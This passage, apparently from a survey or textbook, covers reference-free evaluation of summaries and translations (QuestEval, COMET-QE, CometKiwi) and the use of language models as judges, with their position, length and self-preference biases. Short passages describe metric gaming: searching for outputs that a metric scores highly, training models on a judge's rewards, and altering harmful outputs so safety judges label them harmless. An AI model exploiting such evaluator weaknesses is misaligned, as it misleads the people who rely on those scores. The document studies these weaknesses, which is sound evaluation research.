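*QuestEval*, by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), checks the content of a summary more directly. A language model takes each name and noun in a text as an answer and writes a question for it. A second model tries to answer each question from the same text, and the program discards the questions this model gets wrong. The second model then tries to answer the remaining questions about the source from the summary, and those about the summary from the source.

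Precision starts from the summary. The answering model looks for the answer to each of the summary's questions in the article, and the program compares the two answers by their shared words:

precision = the average, over questions from the summary, of F1(answer in the article, answer in the summary)

Recall starts from the article. Here the program only uses the probability that the summary contains any answer, and weights each question by its importance:

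recall = sum of (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) / sum of the weights

Suppose that QuestEval generates four questions from a summary and three have the same answer in the article, so precision is 0.75. It also generates three questions from the article, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the summary contains answers to the first and last. Recall is then 1.0/1.6, or about 0.63. QuestEval's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.68.

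Scialom and colleagues illustrate the method with an article about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. One generated question was "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?" A correct summary answers "Buckingham Palace", an incomplete one has no answer, and a false one answers "St James's Palace", which the article also mentions. The false summary would still earn credit for recall under the formula, because it contains an answer. The precision half has to penalize the error, through a question about the location that has a different answer in the article.

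Recall and precision are scored differently because word overlap can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" share no words, so their F1 is 0. Scialom and colleagues chose to risk crediting a wrong answer when measuring recall, but kept the stricter word-overlap comparison for precision, which is meant to detect wrong answers.

#### Faithfulness and importance

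Precision can be measured against the article itself instead of a reference, because the article contains everything needed to check a statement. An error such as "St James's Palace" is wrong for every reader. The article doesn't show as clearly which of its facts belong in a summary, since that can depend on the reader. Scialom and colleagues give the example of a contract, where the buyer and the seller may care about different clauses. Two summaries of the contract can both be faithful and still have little content in common.

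QuestEval weights each question by its predicted importance. For each article in the CNN and Daily Mail training data, Scialom and colleagues labelled a question important if the human summary contained an answer to it, and trained a model to predict these labels. The metric therefore still depends on human references through its training data. The weights reflect what the editors of the two news sites tended to put in their highlights, so anyone evaluating summaries for other readers would have to train new ones.

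The results on SummEval show how the two halves divide the work. The figures are Pearson correlations with human ratings of single summaries.

| Metric | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, 1 reference | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-1, 11 references | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| QuestEval, both, equal weights | 0.44 | 0.38 |
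| QuestEval, both, learned weights | 0.42 | 0.39 |

QuestEval without references correlates much better with consistency than ROUGE-1 with 11 references does. Its lead over ROUGE-1 with 11 references is small on relevance, though it clearly beats ROUGE-1 with a single reference there. Weighting questions by learned importance raised the correlation with relevance by less than 0.02 and slightly lowered the correlation with consistency. The weights do carry some information, since the share of important questions that a summary answered had a correlation of 0.38 with relevance, compared with −0.06 for unimportant questions. But SummEval's summaries come from the same news collection as the training data, so this was an easy test of the weights.

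On the XSum summaries from the BARTScore test, QuestEval's precision alone reached a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the likelihood. Question answering seems to catch some factual errors to which a summarisation model assigns high likelihood, but it requires running several models for every summary.

Comparing a text with its source doesn't measure every quality. Ito and colleagues point out that matching content is little help in detecting wordiness, repetition, incoherence or impoliteness. Much of a story's content is supposed to be new, so it can't be checked against the premise. QuestEval still correlated with coherence (0.24) and fluency (0.28) on SummEval, although it has no questions about either, presumably because systems that get the facts right also tend to write better.

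### Predicting the human rating

COMET-QE uses COMET's design without the reference. A trained network predicts the rating from the embeddings of the source and the candidate. In *Are References Really Needed?*, Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021) trained such models first on direct assessments and then on standardised MQM scores. On the 2021 development data, the reference-free versions came close to the reference-based ones and beat the best COMET model of 2020.

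Its successor, CometKiwi, no longer embeds the two texts separately. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, join the source and the translation into a single input, so the representation of "cat" can depend directly on *Kater* and the words around it. The model can also label each translated word as OK or BAD. Some versions learn both tasks at once, with the loss

loss = λ₁ × ½ (human rating − predicted rating)² + λ₂ × error in the word labels

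where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each task counts.

CometKiwi also uses references, but only in its first stage of training. That stage uses 657,000 WMT translations in 24 language pairs, with their sources, references and direct assessments. In the second stage, the model learns from ratings with only the source and candidate as input, the same input it takes in use. The *CometKiwi* team reports that the early exposure to references helped for several language pairs.

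Trained models rely on raters' judgements of other translations instead of a reference. How well those judgements transfer depends heavily on the language. In the team's own tests, the combined output of six models had a Spearman correlation with direct assessments of 0.87 for Romanian–English and 0.38 for English–Japanese. A few ratings can help with a new language. Using 500 examples for each of several new language pairs raised one model's correlation for Pashto–English from 0.62 to 0.65. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports further correlation gains of up to 0.10 over the 2022 version.

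A trained metric can miss errors that are obvious to a person. Ito and colleagues cite a study of methods for cleaning training data, in which COMET-QE was good at detecting faulty word order but not at detecting numbers that differed between the source and the translation. The lack of a reference doesn't explain this weakness, because a wrong date is as easy to spot by comparing the translation with the source as with a reference.

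### Why a reference-free metric is also a generator

Deutsch and colleagues argue that all these metrics share a flaw that better training cannot remove. Their starting point is the structure of a text generator, which consists of a function that scores possible outputs for a source and a procedure that searches for the output with the highest score:

output = the y with the highest θ(source, y)

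A reference-free metric M also takes a source and a text and returns a number. One can therefore put it in θ's place and search for its highest-scoring text:

best output = the y with the highest M(source, y)

A system can't directly search for output that scores well on a reference-based metric, because it has no reference when it generates text. The reference-free metric Prism-src is already a translation model, so it can generate translations as well as score them. A search can also use scores from QuestEval or COMET-QE, although neither was built to generate text.

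The rest of the argument has three steps. First, if the metric M determines which system is best, the winner is already known, because no system can outscore the output that maximises M. Second, a system whose outputs resemble that output will tend to score well, whether or not people would rate it highly. Third, a text that improves on M's best output must differ from it, and will score lower because of the improvement. Developers who kept working to raise M would end up imitating the metric's underlying model, and could never show that they had surpassed it.

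#### Searching for the highest scores

An exhaustive search would have to score every possible text, so Deutsch and colleagues used a shortcut for each metric. For Prism-src, they used its translation model to translate the source in the ordinary way. For COMET-QE, they reranked a small set of candidates from a strong 2019 translation system, keeping the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, they built each summary from the article's sentences, adding at each step the one that raised the score most.

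The search produced a higher score than any competing system in every language pair of the 2019 WMT data and in both summary collections, SummEval and REALSumm. REALSumm contains rated news summaries from 25 systems. For German–English, the best COMET-QE score among the competing systems was 0.347, and reranking raised it to 0.478.

The same outputs ranked much lower on reference-based metrics, often at or below average. The summaries picked to maximise QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores in REALSumm.

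For Prism-src, the search produced the "powerful cat" version of the hangover sentence, which scored −0.4, while the correct reference scored −1.6. If these are natural logarithms, the typical token had a probability of about 0.67 in the wrong translation and 0.20 in the right one. The gap was even wider for a sentence about defending against Mainz "mit Mann und Maus", a German idiom for using all available means. A literal translation, "with man and mouse", scored −0.4, while the reference, "And threw everything they had into our defense", scored −4.8.

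The metrics generally gave human texts low scores. For German–English, Prism-src scored only one competing system below the reference translations, and QuestEval scored nearly all the summarisation systems above the reference summaries. COMET-QE ranked human translations below machine output less often.

#### The best output as a hidden reference

Deutsch and colleagues also tested whether scoring a text with a reference-free metric amounts to comparing it with the output that the metric rates highest. They used that output as a pseudo-reference, a machine-generated text that replaces the human reference. They then scored every system against it with a reference-based metric and correlated these scores with the systems' original reference-free scores.

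| Reference-free metric | Metric used with the pseudo-reference | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 |
| QuestEval | QAEval (based on questions) | 0.88 |

The match is less close with some other metrics. With BLEURT, the average for Prism-src was 0.86, but for French–German it was only 0.16. Still, in most tests, how closely a system's outputs resembled the metric's best output predicted the system's score fairly well.

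### How much of the argument holds

A reference-free metric can be turned into a generator by searching for the output it scores highest, but this alone does not show that the metric is flawed. One could in principle do the same with a bilingual expert who rates translations from the source alone, and the translation the expert rated highest would probably be excellent. The case against a metric depends on whether its highest-scoring output is bad, which only experiments can determine.

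The same goes for the correlations with pseudo-references. A perfect metric's best output would be a very good translation, and better systems would presumably come closer to it, so the correlation would again be high. To demonstrate a harmful bias, one has to show that a metric ranks similar systems higher than people do.

Sweta Agrawal and colleagues looked for this bias in 2021. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the study used BLEU to measure how closely each system's output matched Prism-src's own translations, and found that Prism-src did not rank closer systems higher than their human ratings justified. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias still exists, and that Agrawal's team only found no evidence that it damages the rankings. But damage to the rankings is what matters to somebody choosing between systems. The study doesn't rule out such damage, because BLEU is a crude measure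 of similarity.

Researchers disagree about whether a good judge must itself be a strong generator. In their 2025 survey, Ito and colleagues call the use of one generator to judge another "peer evaluation". They cite Agrawal's evidence that a translation model can correctly rank systems that are better than it on average, and call for further investigation. Thompson and Post's results fit a middle position. Prism-src was useful for judging systems that translated better than its own model, but a reference made the judgements more accurate.

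#### Quality without new human ratings

The evidence that the high-scoring outputs were poor comes mainly from reference-based metrics. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a fair human comparison would have meant rating all the other systems again. BLEURT and ROUGE can also give a good text a low score because it differs from its reference. A low ROUGE-2 score is especially weak evidence because word overlap is a poor measure of a summary's quality. The cat and mouse examples are stronger evidence, since any reader of German can see the mistakes, but two selected examples don't show how often such errors occur.

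The experiments also assume that human text should score higher. This was reasonable for the translations at the time, judging by the professionals' MQM ratings of the 2020 WMT outputs, but by WMT 2025 some human references ranked below the best systems.

The assumption was doubtful for the summaries because the references in SummEval and REALSumm are the flawed highlights from CNN and the Daily Mail. QuestEval's precision should penalise any facts in these highlights that the article doesn't support, so some of the systems that scored above them may have deserved their higher scores.

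#### The effect of training on ratings

COMET-QE's milder bias suggests that the problem depends on how a metric is trained. Prism-src's model was trained to translate, and QuestEval's weights come from the same highlights used to train the summarisation systems, so both metrics may favour patterns that the systems learned from their data. COMET-QE was trained on ratings, including ratings of human translations, and Deutsch and colleagues say this is probably why it separates human from machine text better.

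A metric trained on human ratings can still be unreliable when it is used to search for high-scoring outputs. Reranking by COMET-QE selected outputs that scored far above the human references on that metric. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to favour those with errors the metric never learned to recognise. Ordinary tests of agreement with human ratings can miss this problem because they use outputs that weren't selected by the metric being tested.

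References make this kind of search harder, but not impossible. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates many candidates, compares them with one another using a reference-based metric, and returns the one that agrees best with the rest. This needs no human reference, but the output still shifts towards what the metric scores highly. Deutsch and colleagues accept this, but note that such a system can only approximate the score it will receive later. With a reference-free metric, it can compute that score exactly.

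### Diagnosis and progress

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a system behaves, not to measure progress on a task. They advise against using these scores as evidence that one translation system is better than another. Where no references exist, they would rather spend money on writing some. They also want researchers to return to the older name, quality estimation, so that nobody mistakes these metrics for a drop-in replacement for reference-based ones.

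They make no exception for qualities that a reference can't help with, such as fluency or faithfulness to the source. A summary's probability under a language model is useful to report as a rough sign of fluency. But if it became the goal, the language model itself would by definition be the most fluent summariser.

The advice applies most strongly when developers optimise the same metric they report. Ito and colleagues list reranking, filtering training data and providing rewards for reinforcement learning as common uses of reference-free metrics. After any of these, a higher score on the same metric results partly from optimising for that metric, so developers need human ratings, or at least a very different metric, to find out whether the outputs improved.

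The experiments don't support a complete ban on using the metric to compare systems when nobody has optimised for it. Nearly all of the evidence concerns outputs chosen for their high scores or references of uncertain quality, and the one study that looked for distorted rankings didn't find them. A sensible precaution is to check whether any of the systems shares a model or training data with the metric, because a bias towards similar systems would do the most harm in that case.

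Quality estimation is better suited to the task translators first wanted it for, which is flagging translations that need editing or contain a catastrophic error before anyone relies on them. A sentence that a customer has just typed has no reference translation. The metric only has to identify doubtful translations for a person to check, so a biased ranking of the good ones does little harm.

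## Language models as judges without a reference

CometKiwi was trained to predict one kind of rating from hundreds of thousands of rated translations. A general-purpose language model can evaluate text without that training, because the user can describe the task and the qualities to look for in an ordinary prompt. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM (large language model) judge. Without a reference, the judge has only the source, the candidate and the instructions.

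### What the judge receives and returns

An LLM judge can return a score, a choice between two candidates, or a list of errors.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to score one quality of a text at a time. To rate the coherence of a news summary, the model receives a description of the task, a definition of coherence with a 1-to-5 scale, a list of steps, the article, the summary, and a form with a blank for the score. The researchers wrote the definition, and the model wrote the steps beforehand: find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, then give a score.

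In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and it names the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems need 45 comparisons per question, and 20 need 190. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments, but it may miss small differences, and the scores probably shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes.

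*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) prompts GPT-4 to annotate translation errors as a professional annotator would. The prompt contains the source, the translation, a list of MQM error categories, and the same three worked examples for every language pair. GPT-4 lists the errors, each with a category and a severity. A critical error prevents understanding, a major one disrupts the flow but leaves the meaning clear, and a minor one does neither. A program then converts the list to a score. EAPrompt, a closely related method, deducts 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. If the judge marked "one powerful cat" as critical instead of major, the hangover sentence would lose 25 points instead of 5.

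An error list also shows a translator what to fix. GEMBA's first version, from *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), produced only a single score. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a later extension, MQM-APE, which assesses how much each error matters and discards the unimportant ones.

### G-Eval's weighted score

A judge that returns whole numbers produces many ties. Liu and colleagues also noticed that one number, such as 3, can dominate the scores for a criterion. Their solution uses the probability that the model gives to each possible score, and not only the score it prints. G-Eval multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

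score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Summary B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

For summary A, the sum is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. A judge that prints only the most likely score would rate the two summaries equally, while the weighted score puts A ahead. GPT-4's users could not see its token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for each score 20 times. If the 20 scores for A were two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s, their average would again be 4.2.

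For coherence on the SummEval data, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.44 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 0.56 to 0.58 with GPT-4. Kendall's τ for GPT-4 fell slightly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how τ handles ties.

### A criterion in place of a model answer

An LLM judge given the criterion "the reply answers the question and sounds natural" can give full marks to both the acceptance and the refusal of the film invitation. The criterion describes what good replies have in common, so nobody has to write examples of them. LLM judges therefore suit conversation, stories and advice, where good answers vary widely.

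Without a reference, the standard for a good answer comes from the prompt and the judge's training. Kocmi and Federmann found that removing one error category from the prompt could change the judge's results substantially. Their original prompt included a category for local conventions, such as date and currency formats. GPT-3.5 put 32% of all errors in this category, and it marked "euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech ticket price. When they deleted the category, about half of these errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. On Czech and German data, the share of system pairs that the judge ranked correctly rose from 81.3% to 83.0%, but on the 2022 WMT data it fell from 89.8% to 86.5%.

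The judge's training seems to supply even more of the standard. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate coherence from 1 to 5 without a definition or steps, its ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.58 for the full prompt. GPT-4 had apparently already learned most of what it needed to judge coherence. This is convenient unless the user means something else by "coherence". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which judges often applied their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confused qualities such as fluency and relevance.

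### The founding studies of 2023

LLM judges became popular because of results from GPT-4 and other models of that period. The table gives Liu and colleagues' Spearman correlations with human ratings of individual SummEval summaries. UniEval is a trained metric that evaluates a text by answering questions about it.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
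| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BARTScore | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The published average correlation for G-Eval with GPT-4 is 0.514, although the four figures in its row of the table average 0.54. Both averages are higher than any other metric's, but G-Eval with GPT-4 was barely better than UniEval on coherence, and with GPT-3.5 it did worse than UniEval on every quality. The gain with GPT-4 was larger for dialogue. On a set of rated replies, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for UniEval and 0.26 for BLEU.

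Even GPT-4 was a lenient judge. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave every summary from one system full marks for consistency, so those scores can't distinguish the system's good summaries from its bad ones. GPT-4 also marked summaries down for faults unrelated to the criterion in the prompt.

In translation, GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4, ranked 96.5% of system pairs correctly in preliminary results from the 2023 WMT test. GPT-4 could not have seen the test data, which covered only three language pairs. The best of the trained metrics reached 95.2%, and the organisers placed both metrics in the top group. CometKiwi reached 93.2% and BLEU 85.9%. On Microsoft's own data for 15 languages, a version of GEMBA-MQM with GPT-3.5 scored 78.4%, slightly below CometKiwi's 79.9%.

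#### Agreement between GPT-4 and people

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers.

| First question | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
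| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4's higher agreement doesn't mean that it judges better than people. Suppose that each person independently picks the majority's preferred answer 90% of the time. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time. GPT-4's 85% lies between these two figures.

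The six models also varied widely in quality, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 and people agreed only about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and agreement approached 100% as the gap in win rates grew. A developer comparing two versions of one system should expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Later tests

#### Several languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu in which five judges scored the same material in 25 languages. Average agreement was only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lower for languages with little training data. Larger models and multilingual training did not improve agreement.

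Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly all the scores are the same. If two judges each give the top score to 95% of texts, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 91% yields a kappa of only 0.05. Mehrabi and colleagues saw this effect in their data.

Their experiment produced 1.07 million scores from four openly available judges, using nine ways of prompting and 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale, but lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32 on the same texts. The researchers also ranked the ways of prompting by the scores each judge gave. The judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.46 for translation in languages such as French and German, but 0.04 in languages with few resources.

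Most of the scored texts were human references, so this part of the study measures how scores change, not whether they are accurate. The study also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 12,565 machine translations involving African languages. With translated instructions, the correlation was 0.46 for Gemma 3 and 0.22 for Aya Expanse. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor wording may explain part of the difference.

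#### Consistent but inaccurate

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people rated the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's r with human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
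| Average score above human average | 23 points | 10 points |

The more consistent judge agreed less with people. A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people, as a program that always returned 70 would be. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly (average r of 0.97, unusually high for this kind of rating), so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. The study is narrow, however, because both judges are old and small by current standards and all the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model.

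#### Creative writing

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used stronger judges on a harder task. Seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five annotators rated the texts from 1 to 3 using the same questionnaire as the models. The figures are Spearman correlations, averaged over the seven judges.

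| Quality | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Agreement on overall creativity and emotion was lower for the machine-written texts, while agreement on originality and elaboration hardly changed. With only 100 texts in each group, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the drops might not recur with other texts. The very low agreement on attractiveness is clearer because it appears in both groups. Showing GPT-4.1 examples with human scores didn't help. For originality, fluency and elaboration, simple measures such as the variety of words in a text correlated with human scores about as well as the best single judge did, at far lower cost.

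### Order, length and the judge's own outputs

A judge can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Zheng and colleagues measured several such biases in the language models used as judges in 2023.

#### Order

A language model that compares two answers often favors the one it reads first. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the training data or the models' left-to-right processing causes this bias, but they tested neither explanation. To measure the bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was deliberately hard, because the two answers were always similar and sometimes even people could not tell them apart.

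The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and treats inconsistent verdicts as ties. Randomizing the order requires only one judgment per comparison and works for large numbers of comparisons, since each system then benefits from the bias about equally often. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues were not sure that it made the verdicts more accurate.

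#### Length

Language model judges pick longer answers more often, but that doesn't by itself prove a bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that human raters also picked longer answers more often on MT-Bench. The models may have acquired the preference from training on human choices.

To isolate the bias toward longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and inserted the reworded list before the original one. This lengthened the answers without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

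*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adjusting scores for length, though this can penalise answers that are longer for a good reason. Length also isn't always the main problem, since controlling for it in Tiwari's data changed the correlations with human judgments by less than 0.03.

#### Self-preference

A language model may favour its own answers when it acts as a judge, because the same training shapes how it writes and how it judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues considered this too little evidence to establish a bias, because the judges also favoured some other models, and because a controlled test is difficult when rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

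In a related result, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even where people preferred the freelancers' summaries. But human raters barely agreed with one another about these summaries, so their preferences are a weak standard.

Using a judge from a different model family than the system it evaluates may not be enough to prevent bias. Chehbouni and colleagues describe "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a system that learned from the outputs of a model closely related to the judge. A developer therefore needs to know which models' outputs a system learned from, as well as who made it.

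#### Newer judges

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in judges that read images as well as text, and found them more vulnerable to padding than to order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the order effect at 5–15%, the length effect at 10–20% and self-preference at 10–25%. These ranges are only a rough guide, because a bias changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. When the answers were nearly the same, GPT-4's verdict changed with the order in 35% of cases.

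### Taste and verification

A language model judge can rate a line of poetry as dull when most readers find it moving, which is a difference in taste, or accept a wrong solution to an equation, which is a failure to check a fact. Both lower its agreement with people, but they call for different remedies.

More capable judges can be better at checking facts. On the XSum summaries, G-Eval's correlation with ratings of factual correctness rose from 0.21 with GPT-3.5 to 0.56 with GPT-4, while BARTScore's was only 0.18. In Tiwari's test, Qwen2.5-7B was apparently much better than LLaMA-3-8B at recognising correct calculations, with a correlation of 0.51 for mathematics compared with 0.03. It was apparently no better at recognising good prose, as both models' correlations for writing were low, at 0.13 and 0.16. Tiwari's figures are rough because each category had only 60 answers.

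A judge that can't verify an answer may rely on how it sounds. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 even about maths problems it was able to solve. The remedy is to give the judge something to check against, such as the source document, a calculator or a correct answer.

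None of these would help with the Persian texts, because the correct answer there is how readers feel. A developer can describe the intended readers in the prompt, but would need ratings from those readers to check whether the description worked. If readers disagree with each other, a single score will misrepresent some of them, however good the judge is.

### The dispute over validity

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing that the scores mean what people take them to mean. In the terms they borrow from the social sciences, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the intended quality. Tiwari's judges were reliable, but the validity of their scores was doubtful.

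Their main objection is to the usual evidence that a judge works, its correlation with human ratings. Human raters often get vague instructions, and studies of judges then give the judges different ones. SummEval's annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Of three later papers that tested judges on these ratings, one used a scale from 1 to 3 with its own definition of fluency, and another used scales up to 5 and 100. The third gave no definition and asked for either a score up to 10 or a choice between two summaries. A high correlation is hard to interpret under these conditions. The judges may also have seen popular test sets during training.

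Some tests of judges don't use human ratings. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists GPT-4-Turbo as the source of the labels for one such benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto.

The explanations that judges give for their scores are also weak evidence that the scores are valid. In the MT-Bench study, people who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have pointed out things they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that research on such explanations has tested whether they are coherent or stable, not whether they reflect how the model reached its score.

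Their position paper reports no new experiments. The complaint about human ratings applies to nearly every metric, since COMET learned from such ratings and researchers justify BLEU by its correlation with them. Poor ratings are a reason to collect better ones, not to prefer an older metric. Susceptibility to manipulation is more specific to judges. In one study they cite, simple changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

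Chehbouni and colleagues accept that language model judges are generally cheaper than people and could be valuable if used well. A judge can also score a new task as soon as it is invented, and most languages have no references to use instead. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* describes judges as a screening tool that developers calibrate against human ratings and don't assume will work in every field. A team could have people rate a few hundred of its own outputs, check how often the judge agrees with them, and use the judge for the rest.

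That check has to be repeated when the judge changes. Kocmi and Federmann warn that a company can alter or withdraw a model such as GPT-4, and that the model may have been trained on published test data. Although their metric ranked systems most accurately, they advise caution when using it in academic work to claim an improvement, and call for more research with openly available models.

The risk is greater when a judge's scores also serve as the reward for training another model. Liu and colleagues warn that the model could learn the judge's preferences instead of getting better at the task. Searching for outputs that COMET-QE scores highly carries the same risk.

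## Showing the judge a reference or a list of criteria

Without a reference, a judge has to recognize a right answer on its own. A reference in the prompt can show it what a right answer looks like, but the user still has to decide how the judge should use that reference. BLEU and BERTScore can only measure how close the candidate comes to the reference, while a language model can also use it in other ways.

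The judge can use the reference as evidence. If the reference gives 1989 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, an answer that gives 1987 is wrong, however well written it is. The judge can also use the reference as an example of quality, to see how detailed or concise a good answer should be while leaving the content open. Or it can treat the reference as a target and prefer the candidate that resembles it more, as the older metrics do. For the film invitation, "Sure, what's on?" is a fair example of a reply's tone and length, but a judge that treated it as a target would wrongly penalize a refusal.

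### Questions the judge cannot answer

The first evidence came from a 2023 test in which Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten maths questions from MT-Bench, in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. Asking it to work through the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6, but GPT-4 often repeated mistakes from the answers it was shown. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved each problem without seeing the answers and the prompt then presented its solution as the reference.

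GPT-4 could work out everything in that reference itself. The reference helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the wrong answers, which could have misled it. The method doesn't help when the judge can't solve the problem.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and experts graded 1,200 model answers to these and to some difficult MT-Bench questions. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. References written by experts largely fixed this. With human-written references, a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the experts better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. For checking correctness, it may therefore be more useful to spend money on better references than on a better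 judge.

### RefEval and RefMatch

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether references also help with these requests. They used 11 openly available judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge saw an instruction and two answers and picked the better one. Accuracy is the share of picks that match the human label, averaged over both orders of the answers.

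The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets. LLMBar-Natural has ordinary instructions. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer has a superficially attractive quality, such as an engaging tone, that might fool a judge. The others are MT-Bench, InstruSum (summaries written to specific instructions) and HREF (tasks such as classification, extraction and rewriting). GPT-4o wrote a reference for each instruction.

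Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts that use the reference. With RefEval, the judge chooses the answer that follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and instructs the judge to check facts against it, understand what makes it helpful, and discourage content that goes beyond it. RefEval therefore combines all three uses of a reference. RefMatch uses the reference as a target. The judge chooses the answer more similar to it, but is instructed not to count shared words if the answer fails the instruction.

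| Prompt | Without a reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF's | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues' | 73.7% | 79.1% (RefEval), 77.7% (RefMatch) |

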